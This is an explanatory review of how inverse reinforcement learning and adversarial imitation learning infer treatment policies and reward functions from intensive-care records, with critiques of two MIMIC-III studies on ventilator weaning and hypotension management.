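# Learning treatment policies from imperfect clinician behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation learning

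## How treatment policies are learned from hospital records

A treatment policy is a rule that gives, for each patient state, a treatment or a probability for each treatment. Hospitals write some of these rules down as protocols, but much of intensive care relies on clinicians' training and judgement because trials have settled so little of it. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) cites a figure of 9% for the share of intensive-care recommendations that rest on randomised trials. However, monitors and drug charts in intensive-care units record in great detail how patients fared and what clinicians gave them.

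Two families of machine-learning methods try to learn treatment policies from the clinician behaviour in hospital records. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score that represents the goal behind the recorded decisions. Adversarial imitation learning does not infer the goal, but trains a policy until a second model cannot distinguish its decisions from the recorded ones. Researchers developed both methods largely on robots and simulated bodies, where the demonstrator is usually good at the task. Clinicians are experts too, but they are also rushed, disagree with one another and are sometimes wrong, and they act on information that is not recorded in the database.

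### From the chart to a dataset

Sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, is a common test case. Besides antibiotics, its basic treatments are intravenous fluids, which restore blood volume, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Clinicians track the organ damage with the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which rates six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, for a worst possible total of 24.

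Take an imaginary patient who arrives with pneumonia and sepsis. A researcher cuts her stay into four-hour windows, and the first twelve hours might come out like this:

| Hours | State at the start of the window | Treatment during the window |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | mean blood pressure 58 mmHg, lactate 4.2 mmol/L, SOFA 10 | 1,000 ml fluid, medium vasopressor dose |
| 4–8 | mean blood pressure 66 mmHg, lactate 3.1 mmol/L, SOFA 8 | 250 ml fluid, medium vasopressor dose |
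| 8–12 | mean blood pressure 73 mmHg, lactate 1.9 mmol/L, SOFA 5 | no extra fluid, low vasopressor dose |

The whole sequence, ending with her outcome (survival or death), is her trajectory. The table already omits a good deal of detail. If a nurse stopped the vasopressor and restarted it twice between hours four and eight, the table still shows one dose. Researchers often coarsen the doses further, for example into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible treatments per window.

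Researchers chose the four-hour steps and 25 boxes, and neither is medically required. Among the studies that Liu, See and colleagues review, one uses ten-minute steps and a single treatment decision, whether the ventilator is on or off. Another sets an hourly blood sugar target from 11 ranges and describes the patient's state by compressing 128 facts into 32 numbers. A third picks a daily combination from 180 drug categories.

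Many of these studies use MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a public database of stays at one Boston hospital. MIMIC-III, which most of the older work uses, holds the admissions of about 43,000 critical-care patients between 2001 and 2012. MIMIC-II is an earlier release, and MIMIC-IV covers admissions from 2008 onward.

### The Markov decision process

Such a table is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of treatments, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a treatment, a reward function $R$, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 18 windows away is multiplied by about 0.83. Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, compare the transition function to the patient's biology,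 which determines the next condition from the current condition and the intervention.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and treatment. For patients, this is true only if the researcher has included everything relevant in the state. For example, a blood pressure of 66 is the same state whether it is rising or falling, unless some variable records the trend.

The quantity that does most of the work in what follows is the Q-value. $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward to expect after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and then following some policy $\pi$:

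$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the policy's average Q-value in that state. If the only reward is 1 for survival and $\gamma$ is close to 1, then $Q(s,a)$ is roughly the patient's chance of surviving after treatment $a$. An optimal policy always picks a treatment with the highest Q-value.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to learn from the table is behaviour cloning. Each row is a training example, and a classifier learns to predict the clinician's treatment from the patient's state. This requires no reward and no model of how patients change.

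A known weakness of the classifier is that its errors can compound once it makes decisions. It learned from states that arose under clinicians' care, so a mistake may lead the patient into a state for which it has few examples, where it errs more often. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a classifier that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. Three days of four-hour windows make 18 steps, so an error rate of 1% gives 0.18 expected mistakes if the patient stays in familiar states, and as many as 3.24 if errors compound. Their remedy, an algorithm named DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right choice in the states it reaches, and retrains. This can't be done with finished hospital records alone, because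 there is no expert to ask.

Later theory is more favourable to cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed classifiers trained on the logarithmic loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability the classifier gave to the recorded treatment. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, one rule serves every time step, and the family of candidate policies contains the expert's, the bound on lost reward grows linearly with the number of steps rather than quadratically. If the total reward also has a fixed maximum, as with a single reward for survival, the bound does not depend on the number of steps. However, pooled clinicians do not always make the same choice in the same state. For experts who vary, quadratic growth can return when rewards accrue at every step, unless a wrong step is easy to recover from.

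Errors seem to compound worse when doses are on a continuous scale. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that are stable by themselves, whereas *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding with discrete choices as comparatively benign. This difference is an unintended argument for sorting doses into the grid of 25 boxes.

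None of these bounds measures how good the expert is. Foster and colleagues bound how much worse the learned policy performs than the expert who supplied the demonstrations, without assuming that the expert performs well. For example, a policy that perfectly copies a clinician who gives too much fluid will also give too much fluid.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the near-optimality assumption

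Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from expert behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a given reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, Chadi and Mousannif describe the medical version as a search for reward functions whose resulting policy comes as close as possible to what the expert did. This is appealing because clinicians find it hard to write down how they trade, say, a better blood pressure now against kidney damage later, but their decisions implicitly contain that trade-off. Doctors can also read a reward function and object to it. Chadi and Mousannif suggest that in medicine it may be wiser to use the reward only to see which variables matter to clinicians, without training a new policy on it.

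A typical algorithm guesses a reward, works out the policy that would follow from it, compares that policy with the record, adjusts the guess and repeats. The comparison needs a premise about how goals turn into choices. Taking every recorded choice to be the best one is too brittle, since two different treatments in the same state can then only mean an exact tie. Most methods use something softer, the near-optimality assumption, which in its usual form reads

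$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}}$$

or, for short, $P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$. The number $\alpha$ sets how consistent the clinician is. At $\alpha=0$ every treatment is equally likely, and as $\alpha$ grows the best treatment takes nearly all the probability. Mistakes happen under this formula, but they are random, and the costlier a mistake is, the rarer.

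Two models of choice share the formula and differ in the Q-value they put into it. The Boltzmann model, familiar from Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses the ordinary optimal Q-value. The clinician may slip now, but the value of each option supposes flawless care from the next window on. The maximum-entropy model descends from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In its now standard "causal" form the decision-maker maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random (entropy measures that randomness). The value of a state then becomes

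$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_{a}e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$$

With $\alpha=1$, a state with one treatment worth 1 has value 1, while a state with two treatments worth 1 each has value 1.69, so states that leave several good options open are worth more. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend this as a description of people with limited ability to plan, who may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections they could miss. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more technical reason for using entropy, which is that many policies are consistent with the same demonstrations and entropy provides a principle for choosing among them.

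An example from Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows what the formula does with a split decision. Patients who look identical in the dataset receive treatment B 75% of the time and treatment A 25% of the time. Dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{P(B\mid s)}{P(A\mid s)}=3=e^{\alpha\,(Q(s,B)-Q(s,A))}\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(s,B)-Q(s,A)=\frac{\ln 3}{\alpha}\approx\frac{1.10}{\alpha}$$

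In the example, the doctors chose correctly every time. A suits patients with low blood pressure and B suits those with high blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. The calculation therefore puts B ahead of A by $\ln 3/\alpha$ and counts the 25% of choices that went to A as lapses. The result would be the same if a quarter of the doctors had learned an outdated rule, or if all of them preferred B and slipped one time in four. A policy that picks the higher Q-value gives B to everyone, which in the blood-pressure case is wrong for a quarter of patients.

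The data also determine only the product of $\alpha$ and the gap. A careless clinician facing a large gap leaves the same record as a careful one facing a small gap, so researchers have to set the scale by hand.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the Q-value gaps are right. They still do not determine the reward. Ng and Russell, who gave the IRL problem its first formal treatment in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, named the difficulty "degeneracy". The extreme case is a reward that is the same constant everywhere. Every treatment is then as good as any other, every policy is optimal, and every hospital record ever kept is consistent with it. (The constant has to hold after death and discharge too. A bonus for each window that stops at death is a reward for survival.)

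The near-optimality formula gets rid of this particular case. Under a constant reward it predicts even odds between A and B, and a 75/25 split rules that out. Other ambiguities survive. The main one is potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define as follows. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, with value zero once the trajectory has ended, and replace the reward by

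$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Let $\Phi$ be minus the SOFA score and ignore discounting. Suppose the imaginary patient, whose score went from 10 to 8 to 5, then recovers and her record ends. The extra terms are +2, +3 and, when the record ends, +5, for a total of 10. If a second patient goes from 10 to 12 to 15 and dies, the terms are −2, −3 and +15, which also total 10. The total always equals the starting score, whatever anyone does in between, and this also holds with discounting. The extra terms therefore shift the Q-values of all treatments in a state by the same amount and don't change the differences between them. A reward for survival only and one that also appears to reward each fall in SOFA predict the same decisions. If an IRL algorithm returns the second, a researcher may well report that clinicians were guided by organ-failure scores, even though the record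 doesn't support that explanation over one based on survival alone.

Skalse and Abate prove that for both the Boltzmann and the maximum-entropy model, the ambiguity consists of potential shaping and changes to how the reward depends on the next state that leave its average over next states the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to more general state spaces and adds that the reward can take any value in situations the expert policy never reaches. In a hospital, those include treatments that no clinician would consider, where one might most want the reward to be informative.

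Skalse and Abate also show that the ambiguity is harmless if the choice model is correct and the reward is used only in the setting that produced it, because all the candidate rewards then rank policies identically. If the transition function or the discount rate differs at all from the original, some rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly are as wrong in the new setting as Skalse and Abate's measure allows. A hospital with different patients, or a new drug, changes the transition function. If the aim is to rank policies correctly, the Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong value of $\alpha$ but to no other departure from its formula, so it is not robust to systematic errors by clinicians.

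### Adversarial imitation learning

A researcher who only wants the policy may not need the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, without identifying that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, based their method, GAIL, on the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each pair of state and treatment, with later steps discounted. They proved that maximum-entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning, with no restriction on the reward, produces a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. GAIL therefore trains a policy to match the expert's occupancy measure directly, without first recovering the reward.

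GAIL does it with two models. The discriminator $D$ receives a state and a treatment and outputs a number between 0 and 1, high if the pair looks like the learner's work and low if it looks like the expert's. The learner's policy $\pi$ trains against it:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the policy and $\lambda$ is its weight. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator outputs the learner's share of the visits to a state-action pair. If the learner gives high-dose vasopressors at a SOFA score of 5 three times as often as clinicians do, $D=0.75$ there and the learner's cost is $\log 0.75=-0.29$. If clinicians do it three times as often as the learner, $D=0.25$ and the cost falls to $-1.39$. Lowering the cost therefore moves the policy towards what clinicians do, until $D$ is one half everywhere.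 The discriminator then contains no information about goals. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) similarly concludes that GAIL is not fully IRL because it recovers no reward function.

Unlike cloning, GAIL matches the states patients end up in as well as the treatment in each state, so training penalises the policy for drifting into unfamiliar states. On a simulated walking humanoid, cloning never got past 60% of expert performance, while GAIL equalled the expert with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also requires the learner to act and see what follows, about as many times in their experiments as it took to train the expert by reinforcement learning. Nobody can do this on patients, so medical versions have to substitute a simulator built from the same records or some correction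 that reuses recorded transitions, and any errors in that substitute carry over to the policy.

### Learning from outcomes, and scoring a policy on old records

Cloning, IRL and GAIL in their basic forms make no use of the last entry in the patient's record. Delete every death and every discharge from the dataset, keep the states and treatments, and they return the same policies. Outcome-based reinforcement learning puts that entry at the centre. The researcher sets the reward, and the clinicians' decisions serve only as a supply of experiments. In the blood-sugar study that Liu, See and colleagues describe, a trajectory ends with +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not; the drug-combination study uses +15 and −15 at hospital discharge. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, then works backwards through the trajectories and repeatedly moves each Q-value towards

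$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

This method differs from imitation because it takes the maximum over all treatments, including those that clinicians seldom chose. The resulting policy can therefore differ from, and in principle outperform, every clinician in the database. It can also favour a treatment whose high Q-value is based on a few patients who happened to do well, and Liu, Ngiam and Feng note that the maximum tends to inflate noisy estimates.

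Any policy that departs from the record raises the question of how its patients would have done. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records of patients treated under another policy. A common method reweights the patients. Each trajectory gets an importance weight, the product over its steps of

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a\mid s)}$$

and the estimate is the weighted average of the recorded outcomes. Patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have given count for more, the others for less.

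The effective sample size measures how much of the data still informs the estimate after weighting. It is usually calculated as $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. It equals the number of patients when all weights are equal and falls as a few weights dominate. In the earlier example of treatments A and B, if clinicians choose B 75% of the time at every step and the new policy always chooses B, each step of B multiplies a patient's weight by 1.33, and a single A sets it to zero. Over 18 steps, only about 0.6% of patients receive B every time, each with a weight of about 177. The effective sample size for 1,000 patients is therefore between five and six, which partly explains why researchers argue over such estimates.

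## Two intensive-care studies that took clinicians to be near-optimal

Researchers who trust the clinicians can avoid much of the argument over off-policy evaluation, because they only have to check that the learned policy agrees with what the clinicians did. Two early applications of IRL to MIMIC-III took this approach, one for ventilators and sedation and the other for low blood pressure. Their premise is still common. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, summarise clinical IRL as assuming that clinicians' actions reflect "optimal or near-optimal decision making".

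### Weaning patients from a ventilator

A patient on invasive ventilation breathes through a tube in the windpipe and usually needs sedation to tolerate it. Clinicians who remove the tube too early may have to put it back within two or three days, but waiting too long raises the risks of pneumonia, delirium and drug dependence. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, trained a weaning policy on a hand-designed reward. They found that the results depended considerably on how they weighted its parts, and suggested IRL as a more principled way to set the weights.

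Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, did this with essentially the same reward. They started from 8,860 admissions of adults on invasive ventilation. They excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or were not successfully discharged from the hospital, then kept the 707 admissions in which the sedative was propofol. They used 566 for training and 141 for testing. In each ten-minute window, the state consists of 13 features, including age, heart rate and whether the ventilator is on, and the eight possible treatments combine ventilator on or off with four levels of propofol.

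The reward follows the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania's guidelines for removing the breathing tube. Under these guidelines, the patient should be physiologically stable (at most 30 breaths and 130 heartbeats a minute, and an arterial pH of at least 7.3) and adequately oxygenated (a blood oxygen saturation of at least 88%, no more than 50% oxygen in the inspired gas, and low ventilator pressure at the end of each breath). The reward has seven terms, whose weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so equal weights would be about 0.14 each.

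| Weight | What the term covers | Sign in the printed formula | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | heart rate, breathing rate and pH within range | + | 0.26 |
| $C_2$ | a change of more than 20% in one of these between windows | − | 0.06 |
| $C_3$ | coming off the ventilator | + | 0.18 |
| $C_4$ | staying off it | + | 0.12 |
| $C_5$ | each oxygenation criterion the patient fails while off it | − | 0.08 |
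| $C_6$ | staying on the ventilator | + | 0.28 |
| $C_7$ | going back on it | − | 0.02 |

### Why apprenticeship learning failed

Yu and colleagues first tried the apprenticeship learning of Abbeel and Ng, which writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. A policy's expected total reward is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\Big]$$

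is the policy's feature expectations: how much of each feature a patient accumulates on average under that policy, with later windows discounted. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a tolerance $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise train the best policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations and return to step 2.

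The expert's weights can stay unknown because a policy whose feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's also has a total reward within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, for any weights of length at most 1.

The learned policy did not converge on the ventilator data. Yu and colleagues attributed this to features that track how long a patient stays and how often the breathing tube is inserted and removed. Before discounting, a patient ventilated for two days adds 288 windows to the "on the ventilator" total, and one ventilated for ten days adds 1,440. The difference may come from the patient's lungs, a shortage of beds or a doctor's habits, so these totals are a poor measure of how well the patient was weaned.

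The theory also requires more than hospital records provide. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends, but they assume that the algorithm can find the best policy for each reward and compute its feature expectations. With only records, both must be estimated. If no policy in the estimated model can produce the clinicians' recorded averages, the gap never closes. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the amount of data needed is about 7,900 trajectories for seven features, $\gamma=0.99$, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the maximum total reward. That is a worst-case figure and fewer may be enough, but there were only 566 admissions to train on.

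### Inferring the weights with Bayesian IRL

Yu and colleagues then turned to Bayesian IRL, which looks at each decision in its own state and doesn't compare averages over whole stays. It uses the Boltzmann form of the near-optimality assumption. For a reward $R$, the probability of the recorded decisions $O$ is

$$P(O\mid R)=\prod_i\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a_i,R)}}{\sum_{a}e^{\alpha Q^*(s_i,a,R)}}$$

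and multiplying this by a prior probability for $R$ gives, up to a constant, the posterior probability of that reward. Yu and colleagues used a uniform prior, under which every reward is equally plausible at the outset.

Ramachandran and Amir, who devised the method, assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward and does not experiment. They also assume that the expert's policy does not change over time or in response to earlier events. A doctor who sedates more cautiously after a failed breathing trial violates the second assumption unless the state includes the trial.

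Computing the whole posterior is impractical, so the algorithm samples from it:

1. Start from some weights and compute the Q-values of the best policy for them.
2. Use those Q-values to score how well the weights explain the clinicians' decisions.
3. Move a small step to neighbouring weights on a grid and score those.
4. Accept the new weights if they score higher. If they score lower, accept them with a probability equal to the ratio of the two scores.
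5. Repeat many times.

The Q-values come from fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that needs no new patients. It goes over the stored transitions repeatedly, each time fitting a regression model (here a set of decision trees) to the latest estimates.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the sampler's ability, in principle, to return a range of plausible ones is useful. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner acting under this uncertainty should use the best policy for the average of the plausible rewards. Yu and colleagues, however, report only the single set of weights the process settled on.

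The derivation may also have a problem. The denominators in the formula depend on the reward, because every Q-value does, but both papers write the posterior as if they were a single constant. Taken literally, that version favours any reward that raises all the Q-values together, even though such a reward does not help explain why a clinician chose one treatment over another. The inferred weights fit this pattern. The four terms with a plus sign received 0.84 of the total weight, compared with 0.57 if all seven were equal, and the three penalties shared the remaining 0.16. This may be a coincidence, because Yu and colleagues describe the fit they plotted as one action's share of the total over all actions, which suggests that their program used the full denominators.

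### Did clinicians put stability above oxygenation?

The main clinical finding of Yu and colleagues is that doctors pay more attention to physiological stability than to the oxygenation criteria. The weight was 0.26 for stable vital signs and 0.08 for the oxygenation criteria. In a feature-importance analysis, age, heart rate and breathing rate mattered most to the learned policy.

The agreement figures make this hard to accept as it stands. They give the share of test windows in which a policy chose the same treatment as the clinicians:

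| Weights used | Both decisions | Ventilator | Sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred by IRL | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| All equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random, first set | 23.5% | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Random, second set | 14.1% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Random, third set | 17.2% | 34.9% | 54.1% |

Equal weights, which contain no information about what clinicians want, did almost as well as the inferred ones. They also led to a policy with the same three most important features, so the emphasis on heart rate and breathing rate doesn't depend on inferring anything from clinicians. Because rewards are ambiguous, one would expect such different weights to perform similarly, though Yu and colleagues call the result surprising. However, some weights in the comparison did much worse than others.

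The 99.7% agreement on ventilation is less impressive than it looks. The test set has about 1,065 windows per admission, and the state includes whether the ventilator is on. If a typical patient goes on or off the ventilator twice, a rule that always leaves it as it is, and so never takes anyone off, would agree with clinicians 99.8% of the time. A useful test would measure agreement in the windows around each removal of the tube, because the policy is meant to decide when to remove it.

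The largest weight is also hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues describe $C_6$ as the cost of extra time on the ventilator and conclude that doctors give it high priority. However, their printed formula adds this term to the reward, and the weights cannot be negative. Read literally, the inferred value of 0.28 means that doctors prefer to keep patients on the ventilator. Prasad and colleagues print the same plus sign and also describe a penalty, but they allow negative constants, so their term could still be a penalty. The plus sign in Yu and colleagues' formula may be a misprint. Even with the sign settled, the weights are difficult to compare, because $C_6$ can apply every ten minutes and $C_3$ only when a patient comes off the ventilator.

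### How the records became "presumably optimal"

Yu and colleagues describe their data as "presumably optimal" treatment trajectories. Part of the justification is that they excluded every admission that did not end in a successful discharge. They took this exclusion from Prasad and colleagues, who argued that patients who die in intensive care die largely for reasons other than ventilation, and that better weaning from the ventilator would probably not have saved them.

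This argument has some merit, because the death of a patient with untreatable heart failure is weak evidence about the propofol dose. But Prasad and colleagues also cite evidence linking prolonged ventilation and over-sedation to higher mortality. Some of the excluded deaths may therefore be cases in which weaning went wrong.

Suppose that clinicians take 100 patients off the ventilator early and 10 die, and take 100 similar patients off late and 20 die. Excluding the patients who died leaves 90 early patients and 80 late ones. Early removal then makes up 53% of the cases instead of 50%, and this small shift is the only sign left in the data that the death rate was twice as high with late removal. An IRL algorithm would infer that clinicians are nearly indifferent between the two.

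Prasad and colleagues call the same kind of records "sub-optimal". Neither label is based on a measurement of how good the care was. Outcome-based learning can learn from mediocre decisions if they vary enough, but IRL needs good decisions because it infers the goal from them alone.

*Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* (Yu, Ren and Liu, 2019), a poster from the same year, also uses the phrase "presumably optimal". The method first uses a small decision tree to find the factors that most influence death from sepsis, then infers from clinicians' decisions how to weight them. The tree singled out the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and the prothrombin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots. Patient outcomes therefore help determine which factors enter the reward, but the weights still rest on the assumption that clinicians treated well.

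### Adversarial IRL

The study of low blood pressure uses a different method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to recover a reward, which GAIL does not, from the same kind of contest between policy and discriminator. AIRL builds the learner's policy $\pi$ into the discriminator:

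$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here a high $D$ means the decision looks like the expert's, the reverse of the GAIL convention above. At the end of training $D$ is one half everywhere, as in GAIL, but this now requires $e^f=\pi(a\mid s)$. So $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's probability for each treatment. If clinicians give treatment B to 75% of similar patients and A to 25%, $f$ is $-0.29$ for B and $-1.39$ for A. The gap of 1.10 is $\ln 3$, which the near-optimality formula also gives with $\alpha=1$.

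So far $f$ is little more than a reward for copying clinicians. To get closer to a goal, Fu and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ are potential shaping, with $h$ in the role of $\Phi$. They account for the part of $f$ that reflects where a treatment is likely to lead, so $g$ describes how desirable the present state is in itself. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the expert is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, the true reward depends only on the state, and a given treatment in a given state always leads to the same next state. The proof also requires a technical condition on how states connect.

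In their simulations, the demonstrators were policies trained on a known reward. AIRL imitated them about as well as GAIL did, and it did much better when the environment changed after training. But patients do not respond identically to the same dose, and clinicians are not trained on a known reward.

### Low blood pressure

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, adapted AIRL to work from records alone ("batch" data). Their cohort has 16,502 patients aged over 15, each with 6 to 360 hours of data divided into half-hour windows. Treatment is one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. They did not select patients by survival, so the assumption that clinicians chose well comes entirely from the algorithm.

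Like GAIL, the original AIRL has to try out its policy. The batch version does this on simulated patients, as follows.

1. **Warm start.** Train a policy by behaviour cloning, so that the adversarial stage begins close to what clinicians did.
2. **Simulate patients.** When the policy picks a treatment, find the $k$ recorded patients in the most similar states who received it, and use the next state of one of them. If there are too few, increase $k$ or accept patients who had a similar treatment.
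3. **Train the discriminator** to tell simulated transitions from recorded ones.
4. **Update the reward** to $\log D-\log(1-D)$. With AIRL's discriminator this equals $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is $f$ plus a bonus for less predictable choices.
5. **Retrain the policy** on that reward and go back to step 2.

An advantage of the nearest-neighbour model in step 2 is that every simulated step ends in a state some real patient reached. The model is least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, because the neighbours are then few or not very similar. It also can't correct for patient differences that the state omits. If doctors gave high doses to patients who looked sicker than their charts suggested, the simulator will make high doses look harmful.

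For step 3, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used a Wasserstein discriminator because the ordinary kind was sometimes unstable. A Wasserstein discriminator gives each transition a score instead of a probability, and is trained to maximise the difference between the average scores of recorded and simulated transitions. Clipping its weights to a fixed range stops the scores from growing without limit. Fu and colleagues analysed a version that trains the discriminator as an ordinary classifier, so their results do not necessarily apply to this one.

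The warm start matters too, and not only in medicine. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) also added supervised guidance from experts after AIRL ran into difficulty in poker, where players cannot see all the cards.

To make the reward readable, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez interviewed intensivists (intensive-care specialists), who tended to think of measurements in categories such as acceptable or concerning. The state-only part $g$ is therefore a neural network that works like a decision tree. It sorts each of five measurements (mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate) into low, medium or high, using cut-offs it learns, and gives each of the $3^5=243$ combinations its own reward. A penalty on non-zero rewards left about 73 combinations with non-negligible rewards.

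This format leaves out one of their own examples of a clinical goal, which is to keep the vasopressor dose low because too much can itself cause shock. They point out that an intensivist asked about low blood pressure may say that the aim is to raise it and forget to mention limiting the dose. None of the five measurements is a dose, so if clinicians hold back on vasopressors for this reason, $g$ can reflect it only indirectly, through the drug's effects on heart rate, urine output and so on.

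### What the intensivist made of the reward

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed the learned reward to one practising intensivist, who agreed with its overall direction. The reward rose with blood pressure and urine output, which he confirmed clinicians aim to raise with fluids and vasopressors. The cut-off for low urine output matched his own. The reward also rose with changes in heart rate, lactate and creatinine that he associated with better health, although the treatments do not target these directly.

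The line for low blood pressure was at about 47 mmHg, lower than he expected. He thought it could still make sense, since a doctor might act at 55 to keep a patient from reaching 47. The 55 would then be part of the doctor's policy, and the 47 part of the reward.

He was less convinced by the intermediate rewards. In places the reward penalised creatinine, a marker of kidney function, more than blood pressure. This ran against his intuition, because fluids and vasopressors affect blood pressure much more than creatinine. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that such oddities arise because the reward reproduces clinicians' behaviour only approximately. When they ran the algorithm several times, the most extreme rewards stayed much the same, but the order of the intermediate ones, which the intensivist had doubted, varied.

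The review was worthwhile, and it was possible only because the reward was readable. But it is weak evidence that the algorithm discovered anything, because an intensivist would probably have approved of any reward that favoured normal blood pressure and working kidneys, even one written without using any patient data.

### Agreement with clinicians as a test

Both studies use agreement with clinicians as their main numerical test. For low blood pressure, the supervised policy from the warm start agreed with clinicians in 73.69% of held-out windows. Agreement fell to 71.08% after batch AIRL with an unrestricted reward, and to 64.43% with the readable reward. The policy that best predicted clinicians' decisions was therefore the one Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had before IRL began. The learned reward is useful only if it helps explain those decisions, which agreement does not measure.

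In a follow-up study, *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) applied a related adversarial method to 9,404 MIMIC-III stays and based the reward on the patient's predicted next state. They compared a linear reward, which treats a higher measurement as always better or always worse, with an additive one that can favour a middle range. Agreement with clinicians was 74.8% with the linear reward and 74.7% with the additive one.

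The additive reward rose once mean blood pressure passed 65 and fell again above 100, in line with the normal range. The linear reward increased as systolic pressure fell, lactate rose and coma deepened, even though doctors were treating these patients for low blood pressure. The resulting policy gave fluids but never vasopressors.

Chang and colleagues also found that much of the agreement came from a constraint that keeps the policy close to a behaviour-cloning policy early in training. Without it, agreement for the additive reward fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. They warn that such constraints alone can make a policy score well, whatever reward it has learned. The warm start in the earlier study raises the same concern, because its policies also started out imitating clinicians.

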